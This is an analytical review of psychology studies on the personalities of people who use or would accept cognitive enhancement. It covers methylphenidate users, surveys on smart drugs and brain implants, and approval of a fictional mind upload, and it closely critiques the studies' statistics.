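In a smaller study, *Applying personality theory to a group of police bodyguards*, Gomà-i-Freixanet and Wismeijer gave Eysenck's questionnaire and Zuckerman's scale to all 20 members of the Catalan government's bodyguard unit. The bodyguards' personalities resembled those of other people who take physical risks to protect someone. But the police had selected these 20, so their scores may partly reflect what the police look for. The German police applicants who played trust games are better evidence about self-selection because they had not yet been hired. They were more trustworthy than people who had not applied. Living organ donors may be no fonder of risk than anyone else and accept it because they care enough about the recipient, but no one seems to have compared them with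 other people on Zuckerman's scale.

This objection refutes the idea that accepting a personal risk is evidence of bad character. It does not show that the first implant users would resemble bodyguards or donors, who take risks for other people's benefit. So what a candidate hopes to gain is probably a better guide to character than how much danger they will accept.

Risk-tolerant volunteers could still harm others without meaning to. The Japanese volunteers who skip the waiting period endanger themselves, but traces of a previous trial's drug in their bodies could also distort results that later patients depend on. Similarly, if the first implant users tend to dismiss headaches and strange sensations, they may report fewer side effects than cautious people would, and later users could think the device is safer than it is.

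## Healthy people who take stimulants to think better

Some healthy people take methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, to try to think better. Doctors prescribe it for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). These users differ from drug-trial volunteers, who accept a risk for money, and from people who buy a headset, who mostly want entertainment. They need someone to supply the drug, but no doctor or employer picks them, so they come close to a purely self-selected group of people who have tried to enhance themselves. In a small but careful study from Zurich, such users were more impulsive and more Machiavellian than similar people who did not take the drug. Larger surveys support the finding on impulsivity but leave the one on Machiavellianism in doubt.

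### Twenty-five regular users

For *Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Individuals* (2015), Maier, Wunderli and colleagues looked for people who had taken methylphenidate at least 25 times to improve their thinking and had used it regularly in the past six months. They advertised at Zurich's two main universities and on the internet, and wrote to people from an earlier survey. Ninety-four users responded. The researchers turned away anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis or heavy use of other drugs, tested 32 people and kept 25. Most were students. On average, they had used methylphenidate for nearly three years and took a modest two and a half 10 mg tablets a week.

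The 39 controls matched the users in age, sex, education, verbal intelligence and smoking. Maier and colleagues call them stimulant-naive, though three reported having taken cocaine.

Most research on drug use relies on what people admit to, but this team also tested hair and urine. A 6 cm strand of hair holds traces of drugs taken over roughly the past six months, and the amount of methylphenidate in the users' hair correlated at 0.64 with the weekly dose they reported. Participants had to stay off the drug for at least 72 hours before the tests. The average user had last taken it 41 days earlier, and only one user's urine contained traces of it, so the results describe people who were not under its influence.

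Besides completing questionnaires, the participants played two games in which they decided how much another player received. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. The researchers converted the points into Swiss francs, so being generous cost the participants money.

In the table, p is the probability of finding a gap at least that large if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

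| Measure | Controls (39) | Users (25) | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 89.7 | 97.0 | 0.64 | 0.013 |
| Impulsivity | 61.6 | 66.8 | 0.53 | 0.036 |
| Novelty seeking | 21.8 | 24.6 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Antisocial traits | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.049 |
| Narcissistic traits | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.219 |
| Recognising other people's emotions | 25.4 | 23.0 | −0.56 | 0.026 |
| Feeling other people's emotions | 5.1 | 4.7 | −0.36 | 0.159 |
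| Number of social contacts | 21.5 | 17.8 | −0.55 | 0.031 |
| Points given away, Dictator Game | 16.6 | 10.3 | −0.55 | 0.032 |
| Points given away, Distribution Game | 19.0 | 17.0 | −0.23 | 0.381 |

The gap in Machiavellianism is about as large as the one Carnahan and McFarland found with the same questionnaire among men who answered the prison advertisement (0.56). The Dictator Game makes it more convincing, because the users gave away 38 per cent less real money than the controls did, as well as agreeing with more cynical statements.

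Maier and colleagues had also expected the users to be more narcissistic, but the difference was too small to establish that. They still write that the users showed the dark triad pattern, partly because narcissism and Machiavellianism were correlated among their participants. That correlation doesn't show that the users were more narcissistic, because a group can be above average on one of two correlated traits but not the other, just as a group can be heavier than average without being taller.

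### Curiosity, attention and breaking rules

The questionnaire divides novelty seeking into four parts, and the users differed clearly from the controls in only one, disorderliness, which concerns dislike of rules (d = 0.84). The difference in the part that measures curiosity was just 0.21, so the users were not unusually drawn to new things.

The stimulant users may have been people who did not mind breaking a rule. Having to take a prescription drug without a prescription should put off rule-followers, whatever they think of enhancement. Disorderliness and Machiavellianism were also correlated with each other, so the drug's legal status could explain some of the gap in Machiavellianism. Getting a licensed implant would break no rule, so this part of the skew might disappear. It might return if the first healthy users had to go to an unlicensed clinic.

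Undiagnosed ADHD is another possible explanation for the difference in impulsivity. The difference came largely from questions about attention, and the users reported many more ADHD symptoms than the controls (12.9 points against 7.3, d of about 0.85). Five of the 25 users scored high enough to suggest ADHD, though none had a diagnosis. Some users may therefore have been treating a real problem, which would make them closer to patients than to healthy people looking for an advantage. ADHD symptoms correlated strongly with impulsivity, but Maier and colleagues mention no such correlation with Machiavellianism.

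The researchers had also expected the users to do worse on tests of memory, attention and planning, since earlier studies had found more stimulant use among students with low grades. The users did no worse overall, and they won more points in less time on a gambling task. Methylphenidate tends to help people who start from a low level and can impair those who start from a high one, so it probably did little for these users' reasoning. Maier and colleagues suggest the drug helped them start studying and keep going.

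### Forty-one comparisons

All the estimated differences are imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in Machiavellianism runs from about 0.1 to 1.2 standard deviations. Of the 41 comparisons in the table of personality and social measures, 13 reached p = 0.05 or lower, when about two would be expected by chance alone. The 13 are not independent, because several come from parts of the same questionnaire, but they are unlikely to all be flukes.

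Any one of these results could still be due to chance. A strict correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 41 = 0.0012, and only disorderliness passes. Machiavellianism, the Dictator Game and the measure of empathy all fail, and novelty seeking was borderline even before the correction.

The study also can't separate people who want to think better from people who are willing to take stimulants for any reason. The controls weren't unusually averse to drugs, since 24 of the 39 had tried cannabis, but only 3 had taken cocaine, compared with 9 of the 25 users. Recreational cocaine users also behave more selfishly in money games. A third group, who took stimulants at parties but never to study, would have helped separate the two explanations.

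The sample may also be unusual among users. The researchers excluded heavy users of illegal drugs, which probably removed some of the most reckless users, and required regular use, which removed the much larger number of students who take a few tablets before an exam.

### Surveys with more users

Three larger surveys asked people about their drug use and their personality. They took the respondents' word for what they had used.

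| Study | Users | Self-control | Ill will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | 25 regular users of methylphenidate | More impulsive | More Machiavellian, less generous in one of two games |
| Grant, Redden and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmedical Use of Stimulants Is Associated With Riskier Sexual Practices* | 230 students with current or recent use of stimulants | More impulsive | Not measured |
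| Sattler and Schunck (2016), in *Associations Between the Big Five Personality Traits and the Non-Medical Use* | 191 employees who had ever used a prescription drug to think better | Less conscientious | No clear difference in agreeableness |
| Tully, Bridge and colleagues (2024), in *The rising use of cognitive enhancement drugs and predictors of use* | 118 students and staff who had used modafinil | Less conscientious | Much less agreeable |

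Grant and colleagues surveyed 3,421 students at an American university, using the same impulsivity questionnaire as the Zurich team. Their result supports the Zurich finding, but they did not ask why students took stimulants, which some take to lose weight or stay awake at parties. Seventy-one per cent of current users scored in the range for harmful drinking, compared with 36 per cent of those who had never misused stimulants. Unlike in Zurich, the link with ADHD symptoms was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

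The German survey is the best guide to ordinary users. Sattler and Schunck analysed telephone interviews with 6,454 employees, chosen at random from almost the whole German workforce. About 3 per cent had ever used such drugs. Use was more common among less conscientious people, meaning those who are less organised and self-disciplined. An estimated 3.71 per cent of people one standard deviation below average in conscientiousness had used the drugs, compared with 2.26 per cent of those one standard deviation above. The second figure is 1.45 percentage points lower, a fall of 39 per cent, which the paper misreports as 39 percentage points. Users were also more prone to worry and stress. They were no more open to new experiences than non-users, which fits the small difference in curiosity in Zurich.

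Low agreeableness was the closest measure of ill will in these interviews. For each extra standard deviation of agreeableness, the odds of having used the drugs were multiplied by 0.941. The natural logarithm of that figure gives a rough d of −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Answers to the survey's three agreeableness questions were not strongly correlated, and the usual correction for unreliable questionnaires moves the lower end of the interval to about −0.3. That is still less than half the size of the gap in Machiavellianism that Maier and colleagues found.

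Both results could be right. Ninety of the 191 German users had last taken a drug more than a year earlier, and many may have tried it only once or twice. Ruthlessness might do little to make a person try a tablet but more to make them take it regularly. Brain surgery requires more commitment than trying a drug or taking it regularly.

Tully and colleagues found a much stronger link with low agreeableness in Britain. On an agreeableness scale with a 40-point range, a person who scored five points lower had about 2.6 times the odds of having used modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that keeps people awake. Low agreeableness was the strongest predictor of use for eight of the ten substances in the survey, including herbal supplements.

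There are good reasons to distrust this result. The researchers recruited partly through Reddit, and 16 per cent of their respondents said they had used modafinil in the first year of the pandemic. But Jones and Newton (2024), in *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”*, reviewed British surveys and concluded that overall use among students was low. The respondents' answers also contradict one another, since 146 people supposedly combined modafinil with prescription stimulants in that first pandemic year, but only 118 reported taking modafinil at all. The published results for prescription stimulants and beta blockers are identical to the last digit, which is almost certainly a copying error.

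Careless answers could even have created the link between low agreeableness and drug use. Most people rate themselves as kind, so someone who ticks boxes at random will get an unusually low score for agreeableness and will also claim to have taken several drugs. That would explain why the pattern extends to herbal supplements, which disagreeable people seem to have little reason to take more than anyone else.

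More recent work mostly addresses other questions. In *What Drives the Non-Medical Use of Stimulants Among College Students* (2025), 78 per cent of the 130 Israeli users had been diagnosed with ADHD, so most were patients. *Predictors of Psychoactive and Nootropic Substance Use Among Romanian University Healthcare Students* (2026) counted 362 users among 402 students, too many to be an unusual minority, and focused on their anxiety about studying. Hedrih (2025), in *Study suggests smart drugs are used for optimization, not self-medication*, describes a London study in which users reacted faster than non-users and were just as accurate. This agrees with the Zurich finding that users are not generally making up for poor ability, but it does not concern their character.

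None of these larger surveys measured Machiavellianism. *Effects of Appearance- and Performance-Enhancing Drugs on Personality Traits*, a review by Zaami, Minutillo and colleagues (2021), states that users of cognitive enhancers tend to have dark triad traits, but it relies on earlier papers and adds no data. The dark triad does not seem to predict whether people merely say they would accept enhancement (*Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, 2026). The evidence that actual users are more manipulative therefore depends heavily on 25 people in Zurich. There is much stronger evidence that they have less self-control.

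### Which came first

Even if regular users are more Machiavellian, the drug might have made them so. The Zurich team tested everyone only once, after the users had been taking the drug for years, so it could not compare them with how they were before they started. If the drug changed them, the study would not be evidence of what kind of person chooses to take it.

Maier and colleagues think this unlikely, because people who had taken more methylphenidate did not have more extreme personalities. But they could easily have missed a moderate effect of the drug. With 25 users and their strict threshold for correlations (p below 0.01), only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have counted as significant.

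Research on cocaine, which acts on some of the same brain chemicals, offers indirect support. According to *Stable self-serving personality traits in recreational and dependent cocaine users*, even recreational users make more selfish choices in money games, and the social behaviour of long-term users resembles Machiavellianism. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which selfishness in such games was unrelated to how much cocaine people took. Its researchers suggested that selfishness might come first and make people more likely to start. But the same result could appear if cocaine made people more selfish early on and had little further effect.

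There is more reason to suspect that other enhancement drugs change their users. Zaami and colleagues report that anabolic steroids act on the brain's serotonin and dopamine systems, and that research has linked performance-enhancing drugs to aggression and depression. Some users also describe feeling power over others. A gym member who seems aggressive after two years on steroids may have been aggressive when he started, or the steroids may have contributed.

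To settle the matter for methylphenidate, researchers could give a large group of new students personality tests and money games, then repeat them after some students had started taking the drug. Differences between future users and the other students at the first test would show who was drawn to the drug, and differences that appeared only later could be due to its effects. The study would need many students, because if 3 per cent became users, 2,000 recruits would yield only about 60. A clinic offering implants could do the same much more easily by testing every candidate before the operation.

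## Who says they would accept cognitive enhancement

Stimulant users have acted on their wish to think better, but researchers have examined few of them closely, and the drug may have changed them. Opinion surveys avoid both problems and can cover methods that healthy people can't yet obtain, including brain implants, but respondents don't have to act on their answers. In four papers published between 2020 and 2026, manipulative and narcissistic people were slightly more favourable to enhancement than others. Interest in science fiction, which two of the papers measured, predicted favourable attitudes better than either trait. In the latest paper, more than three quarters of participants said they would not use an implant.

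### Smart drugs at work

For *The Dark Triad of personality and attitudes toward cognitive enhancement* (2020), Mayor, Daehne and Bianchi paid 326 American employees 75 cents each to complete an online questionnaire about "smart drugs". The employees rated nine statements, including one that such drugs should have a place at work. The researchers measured the dark triad with the Dirty Dozen, a short questionnaire with four statements for each trait.

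Favourable attitudes correlated with Machiavellianism (0.25), narcissism (0.21) and psychopathy (0.18). All three correlations are small but statistically significant. The dark triad and two measures of competition together accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

These employees were judging whether smart drugs are a good thing, which is different from wanting to take one. Someone might think colleagues should be free to use a drug but not want to take it themselves. Callous people might also approve because they worry less about the drug's effects on others.

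The correlation between enjoying competition and approving of smart drugs was only 0.02. Mayor and colleagues had expected competitive people to be more favourable, since a drug might help them win. The low correlation also makes it less likely that the dark triad results arose because some people tend to agree with any statement. Those people would appear both manipulative and keen on drugs, but they should appear competitive too.

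The competitiveness of a person's workplace made no difference overall either. But for someone one standard deviation above average on the dark triad, each standard deviation of workplace competition was associated with an attitude about 0.17 points more favourable on a five-point scale. For someone one standard deviation below average, the attitude was 0.08 points less favourable. Ruthless people might therefore want enhancement most when they have rivals. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers used a method that gives less weight to unusual answers, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

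### Asking people about themselves

Psychologists at the University of Graz in Austria have since asked people whether they would use enhancement themselves. Elena Schönthaler and three colleagues published the first survey in 2022. Dolan (2022), in *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself*, reports that 450 participants read short descriptions of a drug, two kinds of brain stimulation, gene editing and mind uploading, then said how likely they would be to use each method if it existed. The drug, an invented product called VG-13, was described as improving intelligence, attention and memory for 12 hours.

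People who scored higher on any of the dark triad traits were more willing to accept cognitive enhancement, and agreeable or conscientious people were less willing. People with more vulnerable narcissism (being self-absorbed but insecure and easily hurt) were also more willing. All these relationships were weak.

*Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* (Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 257 people online about eight methods, this time including an implant. Participants rated their willingness to use each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The researchers had planned to compare four passive methods, which demand little effort, with four active ones, which require regular practice. The active group included memory exercises, brain-training games and neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a live display of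 it.

Grinschgl and colleagues had put the implant in the active group because its users would need a lot of training. But participants' answers about it were more like their answers about drugs and gene editing than those about memory exercises. The researchers think this was because the description emphasized the surgery more than the training, and they moved the implant to the passive group. Average willingness was 4.27 for active methods and 2.85 for passive ones. The implant scored 2.60, about the same as mind uploading.

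Sandra Grinschgl returned to the question with Larissa Kohlmeier and Aljoscha Neubauer in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* (July 2026), which reports two studies carried out in the Graz laboratory in 2023. The first, with 203 people, repeated the dark triad questionnaire but no longer asked about mind uploading. The second, with 197, also left out gene editing and replaced the dark triad questionnaire with measures of novelty seeking and anxiety and a detailed measure of conscientiousness. The average score for the implant was 2.31 in the first study and 2.43 in the second.

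The table compares the correlations for the dark triad and interest in science fiction across the 2020, 2023 and 2026 papers. A dash means the researchers did not measure the trait.

| Survey | People | Attitude measured | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Interest in science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor and colleagues | 326 | Approval of smart drugs | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | – |
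| Grinschgl and colleagues | 257 | Willingness to use passive methods | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, first study | 203 | Willingness to use passive methods | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| The same paper, second study | 197 | Willingness to use passive methods | – | – | – | 0.30 |

The links with Machiavellianism and narcissism are probably real, since they appeared in every survey that measured these traits, and the researchers had predicted both before collecting the 2026 paper's data. The average of the 2023 and 2026 correlations for Machiavellianism, weighted towards the larger sample, is about 0.17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.25. This relationship is still weak, as Machiavellianism accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in willingness.

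Psychopathy is less consistently linked to accepting enhancement. People who scored higher on it gave more favourable answers in 2020 and 2022, but the correlations of 0.02 and 0.09 in the later surveys could easily be chance. Poor measurement may have hidden a stronger link, because people's answers to the four psychopathy statements did not agree well with one another. In the 2026 paper, their internal consistency was 0.55, compared with 0.80 for Machiavellianism. But the usual correction for this raises the correlation of 0.09 only to 0.12 (0.09 / √0.55).

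The Graz researchers told participants to assume that the methods worked, and nobody had to be the first to try them. This may explain why manipulative people were keener than callous, impulsive ones, even though Alexander Marbut describes Machiavellian people as averse to risk. These surveys may therefore better predict who would eventually buy an implant than who would volunteer for the first operations.

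The dark traits also had much the same relationship with harmless methods. Narcissism had a correlation of 0.19 with willingness to use active methods, such as memory exercises, in both 2023 and 2026. This was as high as its correlation with willingness to use passive methods, such as drugs and implants. For Machiavellianism, the correlation with active methods was 0.13 both times. Narcissists were apparently about as keen on active methods as on passive ones, which suggests that they liked the idea of a better mind and had no special taste for danger or shortcuts.

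Novelty seeking had a correlation of only 0.08 with willingness to use passive methods (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.20). The regular stimulant users in Zurich had scored higher than average on this trait, but mainly because they disliked rules. This may explain the difference, since answering a laboratory questionnaire doesn't involve breaking rules.

### How well the surveys cover implants

The correlations in the Graz papers are with people's average willingness to use several passive methods, not implants alone. In the first 2026 study, the implant was the least typical of these methods. What people's answers about the passive methods had in common explained only about a fifth of the variation in their answers about the implant. Manipulativeness could therefore be linked to the average even if manipulative people were, say, especially drawn to drugs and indifferent to implants.

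The device participants read about also differs from AI-linked neural augmentation. It was a chip that would let them control machines by thought after intensive training. An implant that gave its user the abilities of a powerful AI system would offer a much larger advantage, and ambitious people might respond to it more strongly.

The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. The Graz researchers recruited largely through university mailing lists, flyers and social media, and most participants were young, well educated and female. Few could have afforded a new medical device. Older, wealthier people might answer differently, and they are more likely to be the first customers if implants are expensive.

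### Who would turn up, and why

Newspaper readers and scientists can draw opposite conclusions from these surveys because each paper contains two kinds of result. The correlations in the table are unadjusted, meaning they don't account for people's other traits. The adjusted results come from multiple regression, which estimates how much one trait matters among people who are alike on the others.

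In the first 2026 study, the unadjusted correlation between Machiavellianism and willingness to use passive methods was 0.20. The researchers then allowed for gender, conscientiousness and narcissism, which cut the figure to about 0.12, and for interest in science and science fiction, which cut it to about 0.11. The paper gives these results in points on the questionnaires, so putting them on the same scale as a correlation takes one more step. An extra point of Machiavellianism went with 0.09 points more willingness in the final model. The standard deviations were 1.21 for Machiavellianism and 1.01 for willingness, which gives

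0.09 × 1.21 / 1.01 = 0.11.

A sample of 203 people is too small to distinguish 0.11 from zero. In the 2023 survey, the figure for Machiavellianism fell from 0.14 to 0.05. The figure for narcissism shrank even further, and only interest in science fiction remained statistically significant.

Most of the fall in the link with Machiavellianism, though, came before science fiction was added to the regression, so science fiction cannot be the main reason for it. A more likely reason is that personality traits overlap. Manipulative people also tend to be narcissistic and careless, so the regression cannot separate the contributions of these traits. In the first 2026 study, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism and narcissism together improved the prediction, although none did individually.

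Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer conclude that Machiavellianism and narcissism do not seem to predict willingness to accept cognitive enhancement. This fairly summarizes the adjusted results, but the worry that the first users would be the least safe to empower depends on the unadjusted ones.

Suppose that half of 1,000 adults are science-fiction fans, and that 30 per cent of the fans and 10 per cent of the others are highly manipulative. That makes 200 manipulative people, or 20 per cent of the total. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the fans and 10 per cent of the others want an implant, and that within each group manipulative people are just as likely to want one as everyone else.

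| | Fans | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Want an implant | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Want an implant and are highly manipulative | 30 | 5 | 35 |

Only an interest in science fiction affects the decision, so the adjusted effect of being manipulative is exactly zero. Yet 35 of the 150 people who want an implant are highly manipulative, or 23 per cent instead of 20. A clinic would have to deal with the people who came, whatever their reasons. The unadjusted correlation is therefore the right starting point for estimating how large the skew could be.

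The adjusted figure matters for predicting whether the skew would last. If the implant company in the example advertised so well that the other adults became as keen as the fans, the share of manipulative people among those who wanted an implant would fall back to 20 per cent. If manipulative people wanted implants because they hoped to exploit others, better advertising would not reduce the skew. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is closer to the truth, since 0.11 is compatible with both no separate effect and a moderate one.

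Press coverage of the 2022 survey presented only the unadjusted result. Dolan opened by reporting that people with dark personality traits are more likely to want to enhance their brains with futuristic technology. That is correct as a description of who would come forward, but the headline and opening did not mention how weak the link was. Dolan acknowledged this only further down, adding that wanting enhancement is not in itself a sign of a dark personality. The article never mentioned that the dark traits did not improve the prediction once Schönthaler's team had allowed for other aspects of personality. A reader could easily have concluded that scheming is a main reason for wanting enhancement, which the survey did not show.

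### Ambition and power

None of the four papers measures the power motive, but they do measure three similar traits. Only one of those traits was associated with greater willingness to accept cognitive enhancement.

In the 2022 survey, people were more willing to use enhancement if they held what the psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls self-enhancement values. These include personal success and power over other people, and the term is unrelated to brain technology. *Self-Objectification and Personal Values. An Exploratory Study* describes them as motivating people to pursue their own interests and achieve power. *The Impact of Self-Transcendence on Anxiety Among Chinese College Students* describes people who hold them strongly as serving their own interests by controlling other people and resources. People who strongly held the opposite values, called self-transcendence values, which include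 concern for other people's welfare, were less willing to use enhancement.

*Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* found that both groups of values still helped to predict willingness after adjustment, while the dark triad did not. This is the best support in these surveys for the idea that people who put their own power and success first are keener on enhancement. But self-enhancement values combine power with success, so the link could come from students who wanted good grades and had no wish to control anyone.

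The other two results suggest no link with power. In the American survey, enjoying competition was unrelated to approving of smart drugs. The first 2026 study measured six kinds of occupational interest, including enterprising interests, which cover persuading and leading people. If people who like to be in charge were especially attracted to enhancement, enterprising interests should have correlated positively with willingness to use it. The correlation with willingness to use passive methods was −0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.07. That rules out anything more than a very small positive link, at least for the methods and the kind of people in that study.

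Liking leadership is an imperfect measure of wanting power, because someone who craves control might dislike the everyday work of managing people. But McClelland and Winter found that people with a strong power motive tend to seek positions of influence, so the lack of a link between liking leadership and accepting enhancement counts against the idea that enhancement strongly attracts people who want power. Like the dark triad results, this finding might not hold for an implant that promised far more than better concentration.

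### The link with science fiction

Both Graz teams measured interest in science fiction with 11 statements about how much people enjoy its books, films and series. This interest correlated with willingness to use passive methods at between 0.27 and 0.31 in all three samples, more strongly than any other trait they measured. It accounts for about 7 to 10 per cent of the variation in willingness, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for Machiavellianism.

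Familiarity is one possible reason, since someone who has seen dozens of films about brain chips may find the idea less alarming than someone new to it. But when the researchers asked people to explain their answers, few mentioned science fiction, and those who did mostly used it to justify refusing, because such stories often end badly for humanity. People who are curious about technology may also enjoy both the stories and the devices. In the first 2026 study, interest in science fiction correlated at 0.56 with interest in scientific work.

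The surveys provide no reason to think that science-fiction fans are dangerous. If the first volunteers differ from other people mainly in their interest in technology, they could resemble the people who bought early home computers. They might also be too optimistic about a new device, but the surveys did not test that.

Measured intelligence was almost unrelated to willingness to use passive methods, with correlations of −0.01, 0.05 and 0.05. Men were more willing than women in all three samples. But all the traits that seemed relevant together explained only 13 to 18 per cent of the variation in willingness. Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer suspect that circumstances matter more, especially whether a person's work is mentally demanding. Some participants turned enhancement down because they had retired or had jobs that did not need it. Employers in demanding fields might therefore influence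 who comes forward first more than personality does.

### Reasons for saying yes or no

In the second 2026 study, the researchers asked people to explain each rating in their own words. Anyone who chose 4 or more out of 6 had to say why they would use the method, and everyone else had to say why they would not.

| Method | Would use it | Would not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain implant | 45 | 152 |
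| Brain stimulation through the scalp | 96 | 101 |
| Drugs | 82 | 115 |
| Neurofeedback | 142 | 55 |
| Brain-training games | 155 | 42 |
| Memory exercises | 178 | 19 |

Twenty-three per cent accepted the implant, which is a lot for brain surgery that a healthy person does not need. That is also far more people than any early programme could treat, so the first users would come from the most determined few. We can't tell from the survey whether those few resemble the rest of the 45 who accepted, because somebody who rather likes the idea of an implant may have little in common with somebody who would travel abroad to get one.

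The researchers then pooled all the passive methods and sorted the answers into categories, which could overlap. Of the 223 answers in favour, 47 per cent mentioned better mental abilities in general, 24 per cent an interest in the method or in enhancement itself, and 21 per cent a particular use, such as studying for exams. Some people wanted to get ahead in their careers. None of the reported categories was a wish for power over others, but few people would admit to that in a university laboratory.

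Only 45 of the 223 favourable answers were about the implant, so the reasons are mostly for taking a drug or trying brain stimulation. Some could not apply to an implant. In 13 per cent of the answers, for example, people said that a method seemed safe or healthy, and one person explained that it did not involve entering the body. In about the same share, people liked being able to use a method only when they needed it.

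Health and safety were the most common concerns in the 368 answers against passive methods. Forty-five per cent mentioned harm to health, such as side effects or addiction, and 35 per cent raised safety worries, such as losing control or the misuse of personal data. Moral objections were rarer. About 12 per cent raised ethical problems such as unequal access, 8 per cent felt the improvement would not really be their own achievement, and 6 per cent compared enhancement to cheating or doping.

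These reasons suggest that more people would refuse an early implant out of fear than on moral grounds. That is mildly reassuring, because if most refusals were moral, the volunteers would be the people with the fewest scruples. Refusals out of fear should mainly leave people who tolerate risk, as in the American study that offered participants an amphetamine injection and brain scans. But people may give the first reason that comes to mind, and someone who mentions side effects might also refuse a perfectly safe implant because it seemed unfair.

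Many of the people who said yes would not be early users either. Thirty-eight per cent of the favourable answers about passive methods came with a condition, most often that the method should be safe, compared with 11 per cent of those about active methods. A person who insists on good evidence of safety cannot be among the first to have an implant, because that evidence has to come from earlier patients. The first users would have to be people who set no such condition, and nobody has compared their personalities with those of the more careful group.

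Some people who refused would also change their minds later. One in eight answers against passive methods named something that might persuade the participant, such as thorough testing. One participant would probably use enhancement if it became normal, "just so as not to be left behind". If many people feel this way, later users would be more ordinary than the first ones, and some would use enhancement only because others already had.

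## Who approves of mind uploading

The surveys on drugs and implants provide little evidence about mind uploading, the most extreme enhancement and the one that writers on AI risk first worried about. In 2021 Laakasuo and colleagues tested this worry by asking 1,007 English-speaking adults to judge a fictional scientist who uploaded his own mind. Manipulative people approved of the upload slightly more than others did, but the researchers did not ask participants whether they would upload their own minds.

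### A scientist uploads himself

The story is set in 2050, when Henry Willington, a 42-year-old former professor of neuroscience, wants to be the first person to transfer a human mind to a computer. Getting permits for human experiments would take a long time, and he is confident that his method is safe, so he tries it on himself without them.

In the story, a needle injects a swarm of cell-sized machines into Henry's blood. In his brain, they study one neuron and send the data to a computer, which builds a simulation of it. One of the machines then takes the neuron's place and behaves exactly as the simulation directs. The machines repeat this for every cell, until all of Henry's thinking takes place in the computer. Then they disconnect, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. The researchers chose a method that destroys the brain so that participants would not have to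 wonder which of two Henrys was the real one. Kaj Sotala, whose 2015 review had discussed the danger of untrustworthy uploads, supplied the first version of the story.

Participants answered nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including how moral, acceptable and appealing Henry's decision was and whether he should be punished. The researchers combined the answers into one approval score.

Before reading the story, participants filled in the Short Dark Triad and a questionnaire about disgust. They also judged 12 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workmen. People who find such sacrifices acceptable score high on what psychologists call utilitarian judgement.

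| Measure | Meaning of a high score | Correlation with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian judgement | Finds it acceptable to harm one person to save several | 0.26 |
| Machiavellianism | Calculating and manipulative | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | Callous and impulsive | 0.15 |
| Narcissism | Self-important and keen to be admired | −0.01 |
| Pathogen disgust | Easily disgusted by mould, sores and other signs of germs | −0.08 |
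| Sexual disgust | Easily disgusted by, for example, overhearing strangers having sex | −0.32 |

The researchers describe Machiavellianism as "strongly associated" with approval, which is too strong for a correlation of 0.18, or about 3 per cent of the variation in approval. The sample was large enough to make the estimate fairly precise (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.24).

Sexual disgust, which nobody had worried about, predicted people's answers much better. The link remained when the researchers controlled for political conservatism. In *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (Dolan, 2021), Laakasuo said his team had found the link repeatedly but "cannot make heads or tails" of it.

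The correlation with utilitarian judgement is also hard to interpret, because someone who would push the stranger off the bridge may care a lot about the five workmen or very little about the stranger. Machiavellianism (0.26) and psychopathy (0.23) were both correlated with accepting such sacrifices, so some of those who accepted them were probably callous. Others may have approved of uploading because they thought it would prevent death and suffering.

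### The prediction about psychopathy

The researchers publicly registered their predictions before collecting any data. Preregistration makes it harder to present an interesting result found afterwards as the answer to the study's original question. They predicted that psychopathic people would approve of uploading more than others, even after adjustment for sexual disgust and utilitarian judgement.

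That link was weak. It was significant in the researchers' first statistical model, but not after they removed another link that had turned out not to matter. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism and found a clearer result. In the main text, they call this analysis exploratory and acknowledge that the result was contrary to their prediction. In the abstract, however, they credit the finding about Machiavellianism to "a pre-registered structural equation model" (a model that estimates several relationships at once), so anyone who read only the abstract would think they had predicted it.

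The published correlations suggest why psychopathy did worse. Psychopathic people were less easily disgusted by sex (−0.20), and people with little sexual disgust approved of uploading more. The standard formula for removing the influence of sexual disgust gives

psychopathy: (0.15 − 0.20 × 0.32) / √((1 − 0.20²)(1 − 0.32²)) = 0.09

Machiavellianism: (0.18 − 0.07 × 0.32) / √((1 − 0.07²)(1 − 0.32²)) = 0.17.

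The figure for Machiavellianism hardly changes because the trait was only weakly related to sexual disgust (−0.07). Adjusting for utilitarian judgement as well reduces the two figures to about 0.06 and 0.12. These calculations are approximate because the researchers' own model handled measurement error differently.

The unadjusted correlations matter more for predicting who would come forward, though, and at 0.18 and 0.15 they are too close to tell apart (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about −0.03 to 0.09). So the survey gives little reason to think the first uploads would include schemers but not psychopaths.

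The researchers also left two statements, "I avoid dangerous situations" and "I have never gotten into trouble with the law", out of the psychopathy score in their models because people's answers to them did not fit well with the rest. Agreeing with either statement counts against psychopathy. Removing them was statistically reasonable, but they are the two statements most relevant to whether someone would try an untested procedure without a permit. The paper does not report how they related to approval on their own.

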